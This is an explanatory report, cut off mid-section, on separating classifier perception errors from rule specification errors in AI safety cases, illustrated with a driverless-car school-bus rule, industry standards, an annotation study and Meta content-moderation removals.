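# Separating perception errors from specification errors in rule-governed AI safety cases

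## Safety rules that depend on a classifier

Many AI systems have safety rules that refer to things in the world. A content filter must remove hate speech, a driverless car must stop for a school bus, triage software must move emergencies to the front of the queue, and an autonomous weapon may attack only combatants. No sensor directly detects hate speech or combatants, so a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, must first estimate whether the concept applies. In these systems, the classifier has learned the categories from examples rather than from a definition written by a programmer.

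When a system of this kind does harm, the cause may be a perception error, in which the classifier got the facts wrong and a sound rule was applied to bad information. It may instead be a specification error, in which the classifier got the facts right but the rule required the wrong action. The two can look the same to a bystander.

This section uses an invented rule for a driverless car, *R*: "if there is a school bus ahead and its signals are active, stop and stay stopped". Driverless cars have passed stopped school buses on real roads, and *R* is close to California law. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22454* requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, and not to pass until the lights and the stop arm are no longer operating. According to a California Highway Patrol manual, the reason is that most pupils who die in school-bus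 accidents die while getting on or off the bus, or near it.

### From the road to the brakes

*R* takes one line to write, but a car needs several steps to follow it.

- The world is in some state *w*. Say a school bus has stopped ahead with its red lamps flashing.
- Cameras and other sensors turn part of that state into data, *x*.
- The classifier takes *x* and estimates each predicate. A predicate is a yes-or-no concept that the rule mentions, and *R* has two: "there is a school bus ahead" and "its signals are active". Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, *p* for the pair of true values, and *p̂* for the pair of estimates. In this scene *p* = (1, 1). A car that finds the bus but misses the lamps has *p̂* = (1, 0).
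- The rule turns the estimates into a demand, *R*(*p̂*). *R*(1, 1) is "stop", and for any other pair *R* demands nothing.
- Planning and control software carries out an action, *a*, which ought to satisfy the demand.

In short:

*w* → *x* → *p̂* → *R*(*p̂*) → *a*

The true values *p* appear nowhere in this chain because the car never has them. They are the ground truth, meaning what is actually the case. Even the people who test the car need a stand-in for it, such as annotators who watch the video slowly or an electrical log from the bus that shows when the lamps were on. Similarly, doctors judge a new test against a "gold standard" test, which may be too costly or too invasive for widespread use, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains. An annotator who can replay the video is the gold standard for school-bus lamps, but is not available to the car on the road.

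*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version for driving. It treats the ground truth as a function *T* from sensor inputs to correct outputs, and the learned component as a function *C* that approximates *T*. A misperception is any frame (one input with its output) on which *C*'s output differs from *T*'s. For *R*, it is better to define the ground truth by the state of the world than by the sensor data, because a school bus is still ahead even when a truck hides it from every camera on the car.

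Because the rule says "stay stopped", the duration of an error matters. The car recomputes *p̂* many times a second, and *R* keeps it stopped only while both estimates are 1, so an error lasting a second or two may be enough to let it move. The lamps also flash and can be dark in a single image, so "active" has to be defined over a stretch of video. Salay and colleagues therefore work with patterns of misperception, such as all drives in which the system misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of recorded moments. They also point out that the same mistake can be harmless at a distance and dangerous close to the car.

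### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake on a yes-or-no predicate. In a false negative, the predicate holds but the classifier outputs no, so the car drives on when a school bus's lamps are flashing. In a false positive, the predicate does not hold but the classifier outputs yes, so the car stops for a bus whose lamps are off. Testers run the classifier on cases with known ground truth and record the results in a confusion matrix, a table of true values against estimates. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 video clips, each showing a school bus.

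| | Classifier answers "active" | Classifier answers "not active" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals really active | 190 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Signals really not active | 16 (false positives) | 784 (true negatives) | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the classifier labels positive, here 190 out of 200, or 95%. Specificity is the share of real negatives that it labels negative, here 784 out of 800, or 98%.

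A passenger in a car that has just stopped might instead ask how likely it is that the signals really are active when the classifier answers "active". In the table, 190 of the 206 "active" answers are correct, or about 92%. But a fifth of the test clips show active signals, perhaps because the testers wanted plenty of them. Suppose that on the road only one school bus in a hundred has its signals on. Out of 10,000 buses, the classifier then catches 95 of the 100 with active signals and raises 198 false alarms among the other 9,900. Only about a third of its "active" answers are now correct, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

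*From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. If an HIV test has a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%, and 0.24% of the population carries the virus, a positive result means infection only about 14% of the time. Accuracy alone is an even worse guide. If one bus in a hundred is active, a program that always answers "not active" is right 99% of the time but misses every bus it should stop for. A safety claim that gives a single percentage is therefore hard to use unless its author also states what the percentage measures and what mix of cases it came from.

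The two mistakes also have different consequences. A false negative can kill a child, while a false positive stops a car in a traffic lane for no reason, where another car may hit it from behind. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, by adjusting the classifier's threshold for answering yes. Silveira and colleagues remark that choosing which diagnostic error matters more is a clinical decision, not a statistical one. Similarly, somebody has to decide how many needless stops to accept to avoid missing one bus, because that number can't be derived from the confusion matrix.

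### Safety cases

A company that wants to put such a car on the road increasingly has to write a safety case. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and carmakers, healthcare providers and others took it up later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks for advanced AI models. California's 2026 regulations for autonomous vehicles, set out in the Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, require a manufacturer to describe its safety case when it applies for a testing permit. On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted the first United Nations regulation for fully driverless systems, which also takes a safety-case approach,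 according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the car stops for school buses". Evidence is the test results, driving logs and analyses. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and writers of safety cases sometimes leave it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one framework for AI models in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of argument, including comparative arguments, which infer safety by showing that a system is no worse than some baseline. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* asks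 manufacturers to explain how their evidence supports the case but does not require them to hand over all of the evidence. The department also expects them to keep refining the case for as long as the system is in use.

Suppose a safety case claims that "the system obeys rule *R*". As evidence, the manufacturer offers logs from two million miles of driving, in which the car stopped every time the software registered a school bus with active signals. These logs establish that the car's action *a* matched *R*(*p̂*), the action the rule requires given what the software perceived. To argue from the logs that the car is safe, the manufacturer must also show that the software doesn't miss such buses and that stopping and starting as *R* demands keeps children alive.

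1. The classifier computes the predicates well enough. Either *p̂* agrees with *p*, or it departs from *p* only where that does little harm.
2. Obeying *R* is safe. A car that knew *p* perfectly, and always did what *R* demands, would pose no unreasonable risk.

Confusion matrices are evidence for the claim about the classifier, provided that the clips cover the weather, light and traffic the car will meet. But to show that the classifier works "well enough", the safety case must also connect its accuracy to the vehicle's safety. Salay and colleagues describe an earlier safety-case template with two sample claims. One is that the vehicle will have at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that an object detector finds traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's 87% sensitivity affects the crash rate, and a reader cannot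 work that out from the two numbers alone.

State statutes suggest that the claim that obeying *R* is safe needs support. *R* does not specify when the car may move again, and American states have answered that differently. California lets drivers go when the lights and stop arm are no longer active. Iowa's Department of Transportation tells drivers behind the bus to wait until the stop arm is in and the bus has started moving. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Meeting or overtaking school bus* forbids drivers to set off, even after the lights go off, until the children who got off have reached a place of safety.

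Under the Californian reading, *R* no longer requires a car to stop if the bus driver switches the lamps off while a child is still crossing. *R* then fails to protect the child even when the car's estimates are perfect. Pennsylvania also regulates the bus drivers, who must keep the red signals on until the children are safe. If a manufacturer relies on *R*, part of its safety case is a claim about how bus drivers behave.

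*R* has smaller gaps too. California and Pennsylvania both excuse drivers on the far side of a divided highway, but *R* would halt a car there, in fast traffic where other drivers don't expect it to stop. Pennsylvania buses flash amber for caution before they flash red for a stop, and "signals are active" could mean either colour. A real car would have other rules, including one against hitting pedestrians, which might well save the child. The safety of the crossing would then depend on that rule and on a pedestrian classifier, so the safety case ought to include claims about both.

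California's regulations allow for cases where obeying traffic law is not the safest course. An applicant for a driverless testing permit must certify that its system is designed to detect and respond to roadway situations in compliance with traffic law, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the occupants or other people.

### What the diagnosis decides

Suppose a driverless car passes a school bus and injures a child. If *p̂* was (1, 0) while the lamps were flashing, the developer has to improve perception, perhaps by retraining the classifier on clips of lamps in low sun or by fitting a better camera. Rewriting *R* would not help, since *R* already required a stop when the lamps were flashing. But if the lamps had just gone off and the classifier had correctly detected this, the developer has to change *R*, because more training clips would not make the car any safer.

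Changing the rule may not be easy. The obvious repair is to add Pennsylvania's condition that the children have reached a place of safety, which is much harder to recognise than a flashing lamp. The car would have to find every child who got off, follow each one behind parked cars, and judge what counts as safe. A better rule can therefore lead to more perception errors, so a developer who repairs the rule has to test the classifier again.

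The developer can also restrict use. Regulators use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a system is designed to work, which can include limits on weather, time of day and type of road. A developer that cannot quickly repair either the classifier or the rule could keep its cars off school routes during the hours when buses run. It can do this on the first day, and the restriction helps whether the classifier or the rule was at fault. Without a diagnosis, though, the developer will not know when it is safe to lift the restriction.

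The diagnosis also affects who is responsible for the injury. Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which is responsible for correcting the behaviour, according to an official quoted in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. That may be enough for the public, but it mostly leaves open how responsibility is divided within the company and between the company and its suppliers. Whoever built and tested the classifier is responsible for a missed lamp, while whoever wrote the rule is responsible for a bad release condition. If they copied the rule from a statute, legislators may also need to fix that law.

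Investigators need a record of what the car's system perceived to sort this out afterwards. The notice gives the alleged violation, time and place, but not the cause. The California DMV can ask for camera footage and for data on what the system was tracking. It also requires manufacturers testing cars to report hard braking on faster roads, including the type of object the system perceived, which can be "no recognized object". This object type is part of *p̂*, and an investigator can compare it with the video. But a car that fails to detect a school bus may never brake, so there may be no braking report to compare.

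## What counts as a perception error and what counts as a specification error

An investigator can use the car's log and the video to compare *p̂* with *p*, but needs exact definitions to classify the error. The definitions below use the true-fact verdict, *R*(*p*), which is the action the rule requires when every predicate has its true value. An investigator who has established the facts can compute this verdict, although the car can't. If *R* requires no action, the verdict is that the car may go.

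- A perception error occurs when the estimated value of a predicate differs from its true value, so that *p̂* ≠ *p*.
- A specification error occurs when *R*(*p*) is itself unsafe or wrong by the standard that the rule's authors meant it to serve. For *R*, the standard is that traffic does not hit children on their way to or from the bus.
- An application error occurs when the car's action *a* differs from *R*(*p̂*), the action the rule demands on the estimated facts. For example, the software registers the flashing lamps, *R* demands a stop, and a planning bug takes the car past the bus anyway.

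None of these definitions includes harm. A car that misses flashing lamps when no child is near still makes a perception error. If a drunk driver rams a car that has correctly stopped for a bus, people get hurt even though none of the three errors occurred.

The definitions also apply to one moment at a time, so a single crash can involve several errors. Some schemes record only one error per failure. In *RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reason with rules, annotators give each failed attempt one of four labels: missing necessary evidence, choosing the wrong rules, applying the right rules wrongly, or garbling the final answer. If several labels fit, they choose the earliest decisive error. No label covers a bad rule, which a safety case needs because its author also has to defend the rules.

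### Four combinations of facts and rules

Suppose *R* is the car's only rule, and the car always does what *R* requires given its estimates of the facts. Those estimates can be right or wrong, and so can the rule.

| | Rule right: *R*(*p*) is safe | Rule wrong: *R*(*p*) is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Facts right: *p̂* = *p* | The lamps are flashing. The car detects them and stops. No error. | The lamps go off while a child is still crossing. The car detects this and moves off. Specification error. |
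| Facts wrong: *p̂* ≠ *p* | The lamps are flashing. The car misses them and drives on. Perception error. | The lamps go off while a child is still crossing. The car still registers them as active and stays put. Both errors, and no harm. |

In the bottom right cell, two errors cancel, which could easily happen with flashing lamps. To distinguish a pause between flashes from lamps that are off, a classifier might wait for three seconds of darkness before it outputs "not active". During those three seconds it wrongly reports the lamps as active, which may hold the car long enough for the child to reach the pavement. If an engineer cuts the wait to one second, the classifier becomes more accurate, but the car starts moving while children are in the road.

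*Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes a similar effect among learned models. One model takes its input from two others whose errors cancel out. When engineers replace one of the two with an error-free model, the downstream model loses information it needs, and the whole system gets worse.

The two kinds of error can also occur together. Suppose the lamps go off early and the car has also failed to detect the bus. To protect the child, the developer has to repair both the classifier and the rule. Even with a perfect classifier, *R* would let the car go once the lamps are off, and a better rule about school buses would not help if the car has not detected one.

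A perception error can stay hidden even when the rule is right, if the wrong facts lead to the same action. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If developers train the model only on whether the car should stop, it can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still get every training example right. The paper calls this a reasoning shortcut. The developers then reuse the model in an autonomous ambulance, with an extra rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, the rules no longer require the ambulance to stop for pedestrians, because the model classifies them as red lights. The extra rule is sensible. The fault is the original perception error, which no test of the first car's actions on the training examples could have exposed.

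### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Software engineers drew related distinctions long before cars used learned classifiers. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) separates a requirement, which describes what the customer wants to be true in the world, from a specification, which describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world.

Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants the number of entries never to exceed the number of payments. The software receives separate signals for pushes on the barrier and inserted coins, but none for entries. It can lock or unlock the barrier. The engineers therefore need facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the software does, namely that exactly one push precedes each entry and that nobody can push a locked barrier. Given those facts, software that keeps the barrier locked whenever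 the number of pushes equals the number of coins will keep entries from exceeding payments.

*Gathering Requirements*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, writes this relation as a formula:

ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

ASM stands for assumptions about the world, SPEC for the specification and REQ for the requirement. The symbol ⊨ means that the statements on its left guarantee the one on its right. A separate condition, IMPL ⊨ SPEC, requires the implementation (the program as built) to do what the specification describes. According to the chapter, engineers mostly look for mistakes in the implementation, although wrong assumptions seem to be the more pressing problem in discussions of safety.

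For the school bus, REQ is that no child is hit, and SPEC is "stay stopped while *p̂* = (1, 1)". The assumptions include that the estimates match the facts and that bus drivers leave the lamps on until the children are across. If the estimates are wrong, that is a perception error. If a bus driver switches the lamps off too soon, *R*(*p*) lets the car go while a child is in the road, which is a specification error. Jackson and Zave's scheme would record a false assumption in both cases. The true-fact verdict separates them, because correct estimates would have protected the child only in the first case. An application error corresponds to a failure of IMPL ⊨ SPEC.

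A learned classifier fits this scheme badly because it usually has no specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that nobody has a specification for recognising a pedestrian. A training set is not an adequate substitute, since it lists particular examples, while a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adds that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how far away the system must detect one and how much of the person may be hidden. Until someone defines "pedestrian", the predicate has no definite true value in borderline cases, so an investigator can't tell whether the classifier got them wrong.

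### The car industry's version

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for carmakers, makes almost the same distinction. It covers hazards that remain when nothing is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as broken hardware and software bugs, and assumes that the function the designers intended is safe.

ISO (2022) attributes these hazards to a "functional insufficiency", which is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. The first is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The second is a limitation of technical capability that does the same. Either one leads to hazardous behaviour only when a "triggering condition", a specific circumstance on the road, activates it. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, works alongside both standards, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*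 (2025). ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision since October 2025.

Two of the standard's examples involve road signs. In one, a car's system can't properly handle an uncommon sign because the specification doesn't include it. In the other, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

If the uncommon sign warns of a flooded road and none of the car's rules mentions floods, the car could evaluate every predicate in its rules correctly and still drive into the water, so this is a specification error. In the braking example, the system estimates that the predicate "there is a vehicle close ahead" is true when it is false. With a correct estimate, a rule to brake for vehicles close ahead would have let the car continue, so this is a perception error.

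However, ISO's terms do not exactly match the report's definitions. An insufficiency is a lasting weakness, while an error happens at a particular moment. ISO also counts limited actuation, such as weak brakes, as a performance insufficiency. If *R* requires a stop for a school bus and the car passes the bus because its brakes are weak, that is an application error under the report's definitions.

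The word "specification" causes more confusion because ISO applies it to each component as well as to the behaviour of the whole vehicle. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of an object detector whose designers chose too short a detection range for the car's driving conditions. ISO calls this an insufficiency of specification. But if the car misses a distant school bus as a result, *p̂* differs from *p* and the car makes a perception error. A "specification error" here is always an error in the rule, so a manufacturer can't simply copy ISO's labels into a safety case that uses these definitions.

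### Five hard cases

The following cases are invented, and each puts pressure on the definitions in a different place.

A category missing from a classifier can lead to either kind of error, depending on how the rule is worded. Suppose a car must slow down and leave plenty of room when it passes pedestrians or cyclists, and its classifier can label things as cars, trucks, cyclists or pedestrians. The car meets a woman on a horse, correctly estimates that she is neither a cyclist nor a pedestrian, and passes close by at speed, and the horse bolts. This is a specification error, since the car evaluated every predicate in the rule correctly. If the rule had said "vulnerable road users" instead, the same classifier would have made a perception error, because a rider is vulnerable and the classifier had no label that would let it recognize this. This difference is uncomfortable because both errors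 result from the same oversight, forgetting about horses. The literature is also divided. ISO treats its example of an uncommon road sign as an insufficiency of specification, whereas Burton lists insufficient knowledge of the input domain among the causes of weaknesses in the trained model.

A badly chosen threshold can cause a perception error. A classifier gives a score of 0.4 to the claim that a bus's signals are active. The threshold for answering "active" is 0.5, so *p̂* is (1, 0), but the lamps are flashing. This is a perception error by the definition, yet the learned part of the classifier may have worked well. Burton writes that, ideally, a model's detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. If the scores here have that property, about four in ten buses that score 0.4 have active signals, and the car drives past all of them. The obvious repair is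 to lower the threshold, and whoever set it is responsible. Judging whether the threshold was bad takes many cases, not a single missed bus, because any workable threshold misses some.

A specification error can lie in the ranking of rules that are each sound on their own. Suppose a car is waiting behind a school bus with flashing lamps, as *R* requires, when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. Another rule requires the car to move forward out of the way, and the developers have ranked that rule above *R*, so the car moves past the bus and hits a child. All the estimates were correct. This is a specification error if "the rule" means the whole set of rules, including their ranking. It has to mean that, because neither rule on its own settles what the car should do. A reviewer who checked the rules one at a time would have approved both. If the developers had ranked *R* first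 and a bug had reversed the order, the car would have made an application error.

Suppose a rule forbids the car to pull out "if the oncoming driver intends to turn". The driver may not have decided yet, in which case the predicate has no true value. There is then no true-fact verdict, so the definitions give no answer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima make a similar point about software that predicts other vehicles' behavior. They define perception errors against ground truth, but find no ground truth for prediction, which should reflect the range of possible futures. Ruling out a plausible turn would be an error, but giving a turn a 30% chance is not shown to be an error just because the driver then turns.

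The usual way out is to replace the intention with something observable, such as "the oncoming car is signalling or slowing down". The predicate then has a true value, but a driver who turns without signalling or slowing exposes a specification error. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, discusses an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. The controller can't detect what the driver wants, so it relies on the motor speeding up. But the air conditioner also speeds up the motor, and on a hot day the handbrake may release when the driver has no wish to move. (Concepts such as hate speech raise a different difficulty, since informed judges can disagree about whether they apply even when every fact is known.)

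A classifier can make perception errors because its training labels capture the wrong concept. Suppose annotators label training clips for the predicate *p*, "its signals are active", but their instructions are vague and they mark the signals as active whenever the bus is standing still. The classifier learns to recognise stationary buses almost perfectly. On the road, it outputs "active" for a parked bus with its lamps off. This is a perception error, because *p* depends on the lamps and not on what the annotators wrote. No test against the same annotators' labels will reveal it. The fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions, which are the nearest thing the classifier has to a specification, and not with the engineer who trained it. Medical systems face the same problem when developers train them on a proxy label, a convenient stand-in for the condition they care about.

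### Who draws the line?

Several of these answers changed when the wording of the rule changed. A critic can object more generally that the same accident may count as a perception error or a specification error depending on where the designer puts the interface between classifier and rule.

The crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which *Gathering Requirements* describes, shows how strong the objection is. The plane overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993. Thrust reversers help a plane brake after landing but are extremely dangerous in the air, so the software blocked them unless the plane was on the ground. It treated the plane as on the ground if at least 6.3 tons rested on each landing gear or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. In the rain and strong wind, the wheels slid on water and one landing gear carried too little weight. For several seconds after touchdown, neither condition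 held, and the pilot could not engage the reversers in time.

If the rule is "block the reversers while the plane is in the air", the predicate "in the air" had the wrong value, and the software made a perception error. If the rule is "block the reversers unless each landing gear carries 6.3 tons or the wheels exceed 72 knots", the software had both facts right, and the error was in the specification. The chapter attributes the failure to a wrong assumption about how the sensor readings relate to the state of the plane. The facts of the crash don't favor any of these three descriptions over the others.

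The choice of description affects who is blamed more than how the problem is fixed. Under any of the descriptions, engineers need a better way to tell when the plane is on the ground. But if one company supplies the sensing software and another writes the rules, each has a reason to prefer the description that attributes the error to the other.

A safety case must therefore fix the interface before testing starts. Jackson and Zave used designations to answer the complaint that "one person's requirement is another's implementation". A designation is a careful informal description of how to recognise something in the world, paired with the term that stands for it in the requirements. For *R*, a designation of "signals are active" would state whether amber lamps count and how long the lamps must be dark before they count as off. The safety case should also record who sets the threshold and how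 testers establish the true value of each predicate. Van Lamsweerde observes that the boundary between machine and world is rarely fixed when a project begins, since different designs put it in different places. Developers can therefore move it while they compare designs, as long as they settle it before collecting the evidence.

They also need to settle the standard behind the rule. Jackson and Zave ask whether the turnstile requirement is really about admitting visitors or about the zoo's profits, in which case the developers might recommend selling the zoo. Someone could similarly argue that *R* is wrong because school buses should not stop on busy roads at all. That may be a good argument about transport policy, but it would make almost any outcome at a bus stop a specification error.

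An interface chosen in advance can still be a bad one. A supplier could define the predicate as "the classifier reports active signals". The estimate would then always equal the true value, so nothing would count as a perception error. To prevent this, the predicates must describe the road, not the software's output. Zave makes the same point about requirements in general, for which the environment is "the only thing" that matters.

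Some designs have no such interface. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, there may be no *p̂* to record and no separate rule to examine. Investigators can still establish whether the bus's lamps were flashing and whether the car should have stopped, but they can't attribute the failure to a classifier or a rule if the system has neither.

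## Concepts people dispute: evidence from content moderation

An electrical log can show whether a bus's lamps were flashing, but there may be no definite answer to whether a post is hate speech, even for people who have read it and know who wrote it and why. Social media companies face this problem daily in content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty with the rule "no vehicles in the park". *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarises his view that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". A car is clearly a vehicle, but toy cars, bicycles and a tank on a war memorial lie in the penumbra, where judges must use discretion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that Hart thought some discretion necessary because nobody can fully specify in advance what to do in future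 circumstances.

Hart called this feature of language "open texture", a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes Waismann's explanation that we can't foresee all the conditions in which people will use a word. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people already use them loosely. "Mother" was precise enough for most purposes until reproductive medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child, and the old meaning does not settle which of them is the mother.

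Vagueness and open texture both produce indeterminate cases, in which competent judges who know all the facts still disagree on whether a predicate holds. A vague word has such cases from the start, while a word with open texture gains them when something new appears, such as a coded insult that nobody used when the platform wrote its policy.

In an indeterminate case, the predicate has no true value, so the error in a classifier's estimate *p̂* is undefined and there is no true-fact verdict. The same was true of the oncoming driver who had not yet decided whether to turn, but in that case a fact was missing, whereas here the judges have every fact and disagree about how to apply the word.

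Test scores can hide disagreement among judges. Suppose judges agree on 900 of the 1,000 posts in a test set and split 60 to 40 on each of the other 100. The best possible classifier gives the majority's answer every time. If testers compare it with one randomly chosen judge per post, it scores about 96%, because it matches the judge on all 900 clear posts and on about 60 of the disputed ones. The missing 4% looks like classifier error, but retraining can't remove it. If testers compare the same classifier with the majority vote, it scores 100%, and a reader of the results can't tell that anyone disagreed.

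Courts settle disputed concepts by procedure. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes Hart's system as one in which past decisions indicate how to resolve new disputes on the same issue, so a rule gains content as judges apply it. A platform can similarly let a panel's vote decide whether a predicate applies. If a classifier's output differs from the vote, that is then a perception error by stipulation. A safety case that relies on such votes should disclose this and report how often the panel split.

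### Asking about facts and asking about rules

A platform might try to avoid disputed judgments by breaking its rule into simple features. Annotators would mark which features each post has, a model would learn to do the same, and a line of code would apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same verdicts as people who apply the rule themselves.

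They wrote four codes modelled on real ones. Each lists three features, and an item breaks the code if it has any of them.

- The clothing code, for an office or school, forbids high skin exposure, text or images on clothes, and short shorts or skirts.
- The meal code, for a school, forbids high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
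- The pet code, for an apartment building, forbids dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance.
- The comment code, for an online forum, forbids negative remarks about race, religion and other sensitive characteristics, as well as threats and obscene language.

Each setting had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, annotators said whether each of the three features was present. They never saw the rule, which the researchers applied to their answers afterwards. In the normative condition, a different group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

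The descriptive group produced a higher share of violations than the other group in all four settings, which implies that applying a rule involves more than spotting features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets, but it could be much larger on individual items. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5% of comments, 37.8% of meals, and 63% of the meals that the descriptive annotators found contentious.

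Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap. It remained when they told a third group what the features were for, for instance whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This tested whether the descriptive group had lacked context, since an outfit may count as revealing in an office but not at a party. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference either. The researchers suggest that annotators who know the rule give close calls the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation may harm somebody, while a wrong description is only inaccurate. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

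The gap also appeared in trained models. The researchers trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them all against the verdicts of people who had seen the rule. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and harsher, with more false findings of violation in every setting. On average, switching to factual labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. The results for comments were noisier, and their loss of accuracy was not significant on every statistical test.

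These gaps would probably differ in size on a real platform. The samples contain more close calls than ordinary traffic would, because they include only items in which at least one feature was arguably present. All the annotators were crowd workers in the United States or Canada, and their answers did not affect whether anyone kept a post or a pet.

Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who plans to label facts first and apply the rule afterwards. Suppose 12 of 20 annotators call a skirt short, but only 8 of 20 others say it breaks the dress code. A system that learned from the first group and follows the majority will report a violation that most people applying the code would not. If the first group's answers define "short", the system has perceived the skirt correctly and the code is too strict, which is a specification error. If the second group's answers define it, the system learned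 the wrong concept, which is a perception error. The designation of "short" therefore has to state whether annotators know which rule the word belongs to.

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment can't be neatly split into factual prediction and rule application. Their data also fit a milder conclusion, that labelling facts first may work if the annotators know what the facts will be used for. Annotators who had seen the rule gave much the same verdicts whether they reported the features before or after the verdict. They also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the descriptive group did. The risky practice is reusing labels collected for another purpose, which the researchers strongly suspect is standard in the industry.

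### Three removals on Facebook and Instagram

Real removals can involve either kind of error, and the user can't easily tell which. Three well-documented cases come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until 2021.

In 2016, Facebook removed Nick Ut's famous photograph *The Terror of War* from a Norwegian writer's page. The photograph shows a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook also removed it when the newspaper *Aftenposten* and Norway's prime minister posted it in protest. According to The Irish Times' *Aboutface*, Facebook's staff made such removals after users reported the posts, so the "classifier" here was a human moderator, not an algorithm.

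The moderators correctly saw that the picture shows a naked child. They also seem to have applied the rule as Facebook intended. *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies* (Toh, 2016) cites two former employees who told Reuters that trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove. Facebook's executives then reversed the decision, and one of them, Justin Osofsky, wrote that a photo's historical significance sometimes outweighs the importance of keeping nudity off Facebook. By that standard, this was a specification error, because the rule gave the wrong result even when the moderators had the facts right.

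To fix the problem, Facebook announced that it would give more weight to news value, which is harder for moderators to check than nudity. Osofsky conceded that there is often "no clear line" between images of historic significance and others. Toh also notes that the company trained its front-line moderators to use as little discretion as possible, but judging news value takes a good deal of it.

The second case had the opposite cause. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted an Instagram image for a breast cancer campaign, with eight photographs of symptoms, five showing uncovered nipples. A machine-learning classifier trained to identify nudity removed it. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them. In *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the Board noted that Facebook's Community Standards expressly allowed nipples in posts that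 raise awareness of breast cancer. The automated system had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image.

The rule had two relevant predicates, "shows nudity" and "raises awareness of breast cancer". Both were true, so *p* = (1, 1), but the system acted on *p̂* = (1, 0), which was a perception error. A system that never checks for a health message makes the same error on every such post, because its second estimate is in effect always 0.

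However, whether the removal was a perception error or a specification error depends on which document contains the rule. Instagram had its own Community Guidelines, which allowed photos of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness. Under those guidelines alone, the removal was correct and the error was in the rule. The Oversight Board treated Facebook's standards as the governing text, as the company did, but asked the company to fix both its text detection and the guidelines.

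Meta deployed better text detection in July 2021. In one 30-day period in 2023, it sent 2,500 posts to human review that the system would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. This suggests that the Brazilian user's post was not an isolated case. The figure is not an error rate, because it doesn't include how many of the 2,500 posts the reviewers then allowed or how many similar posts the system still removed.

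In the third case, software repeated a human mistake. A Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, redrawn to show officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, in January 2022, an automated system removed it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the removal to Meta's "banks" of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules. Meta converts each image into a string of data called a hash, which software can use to find and remove matching images across the platform. A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations.

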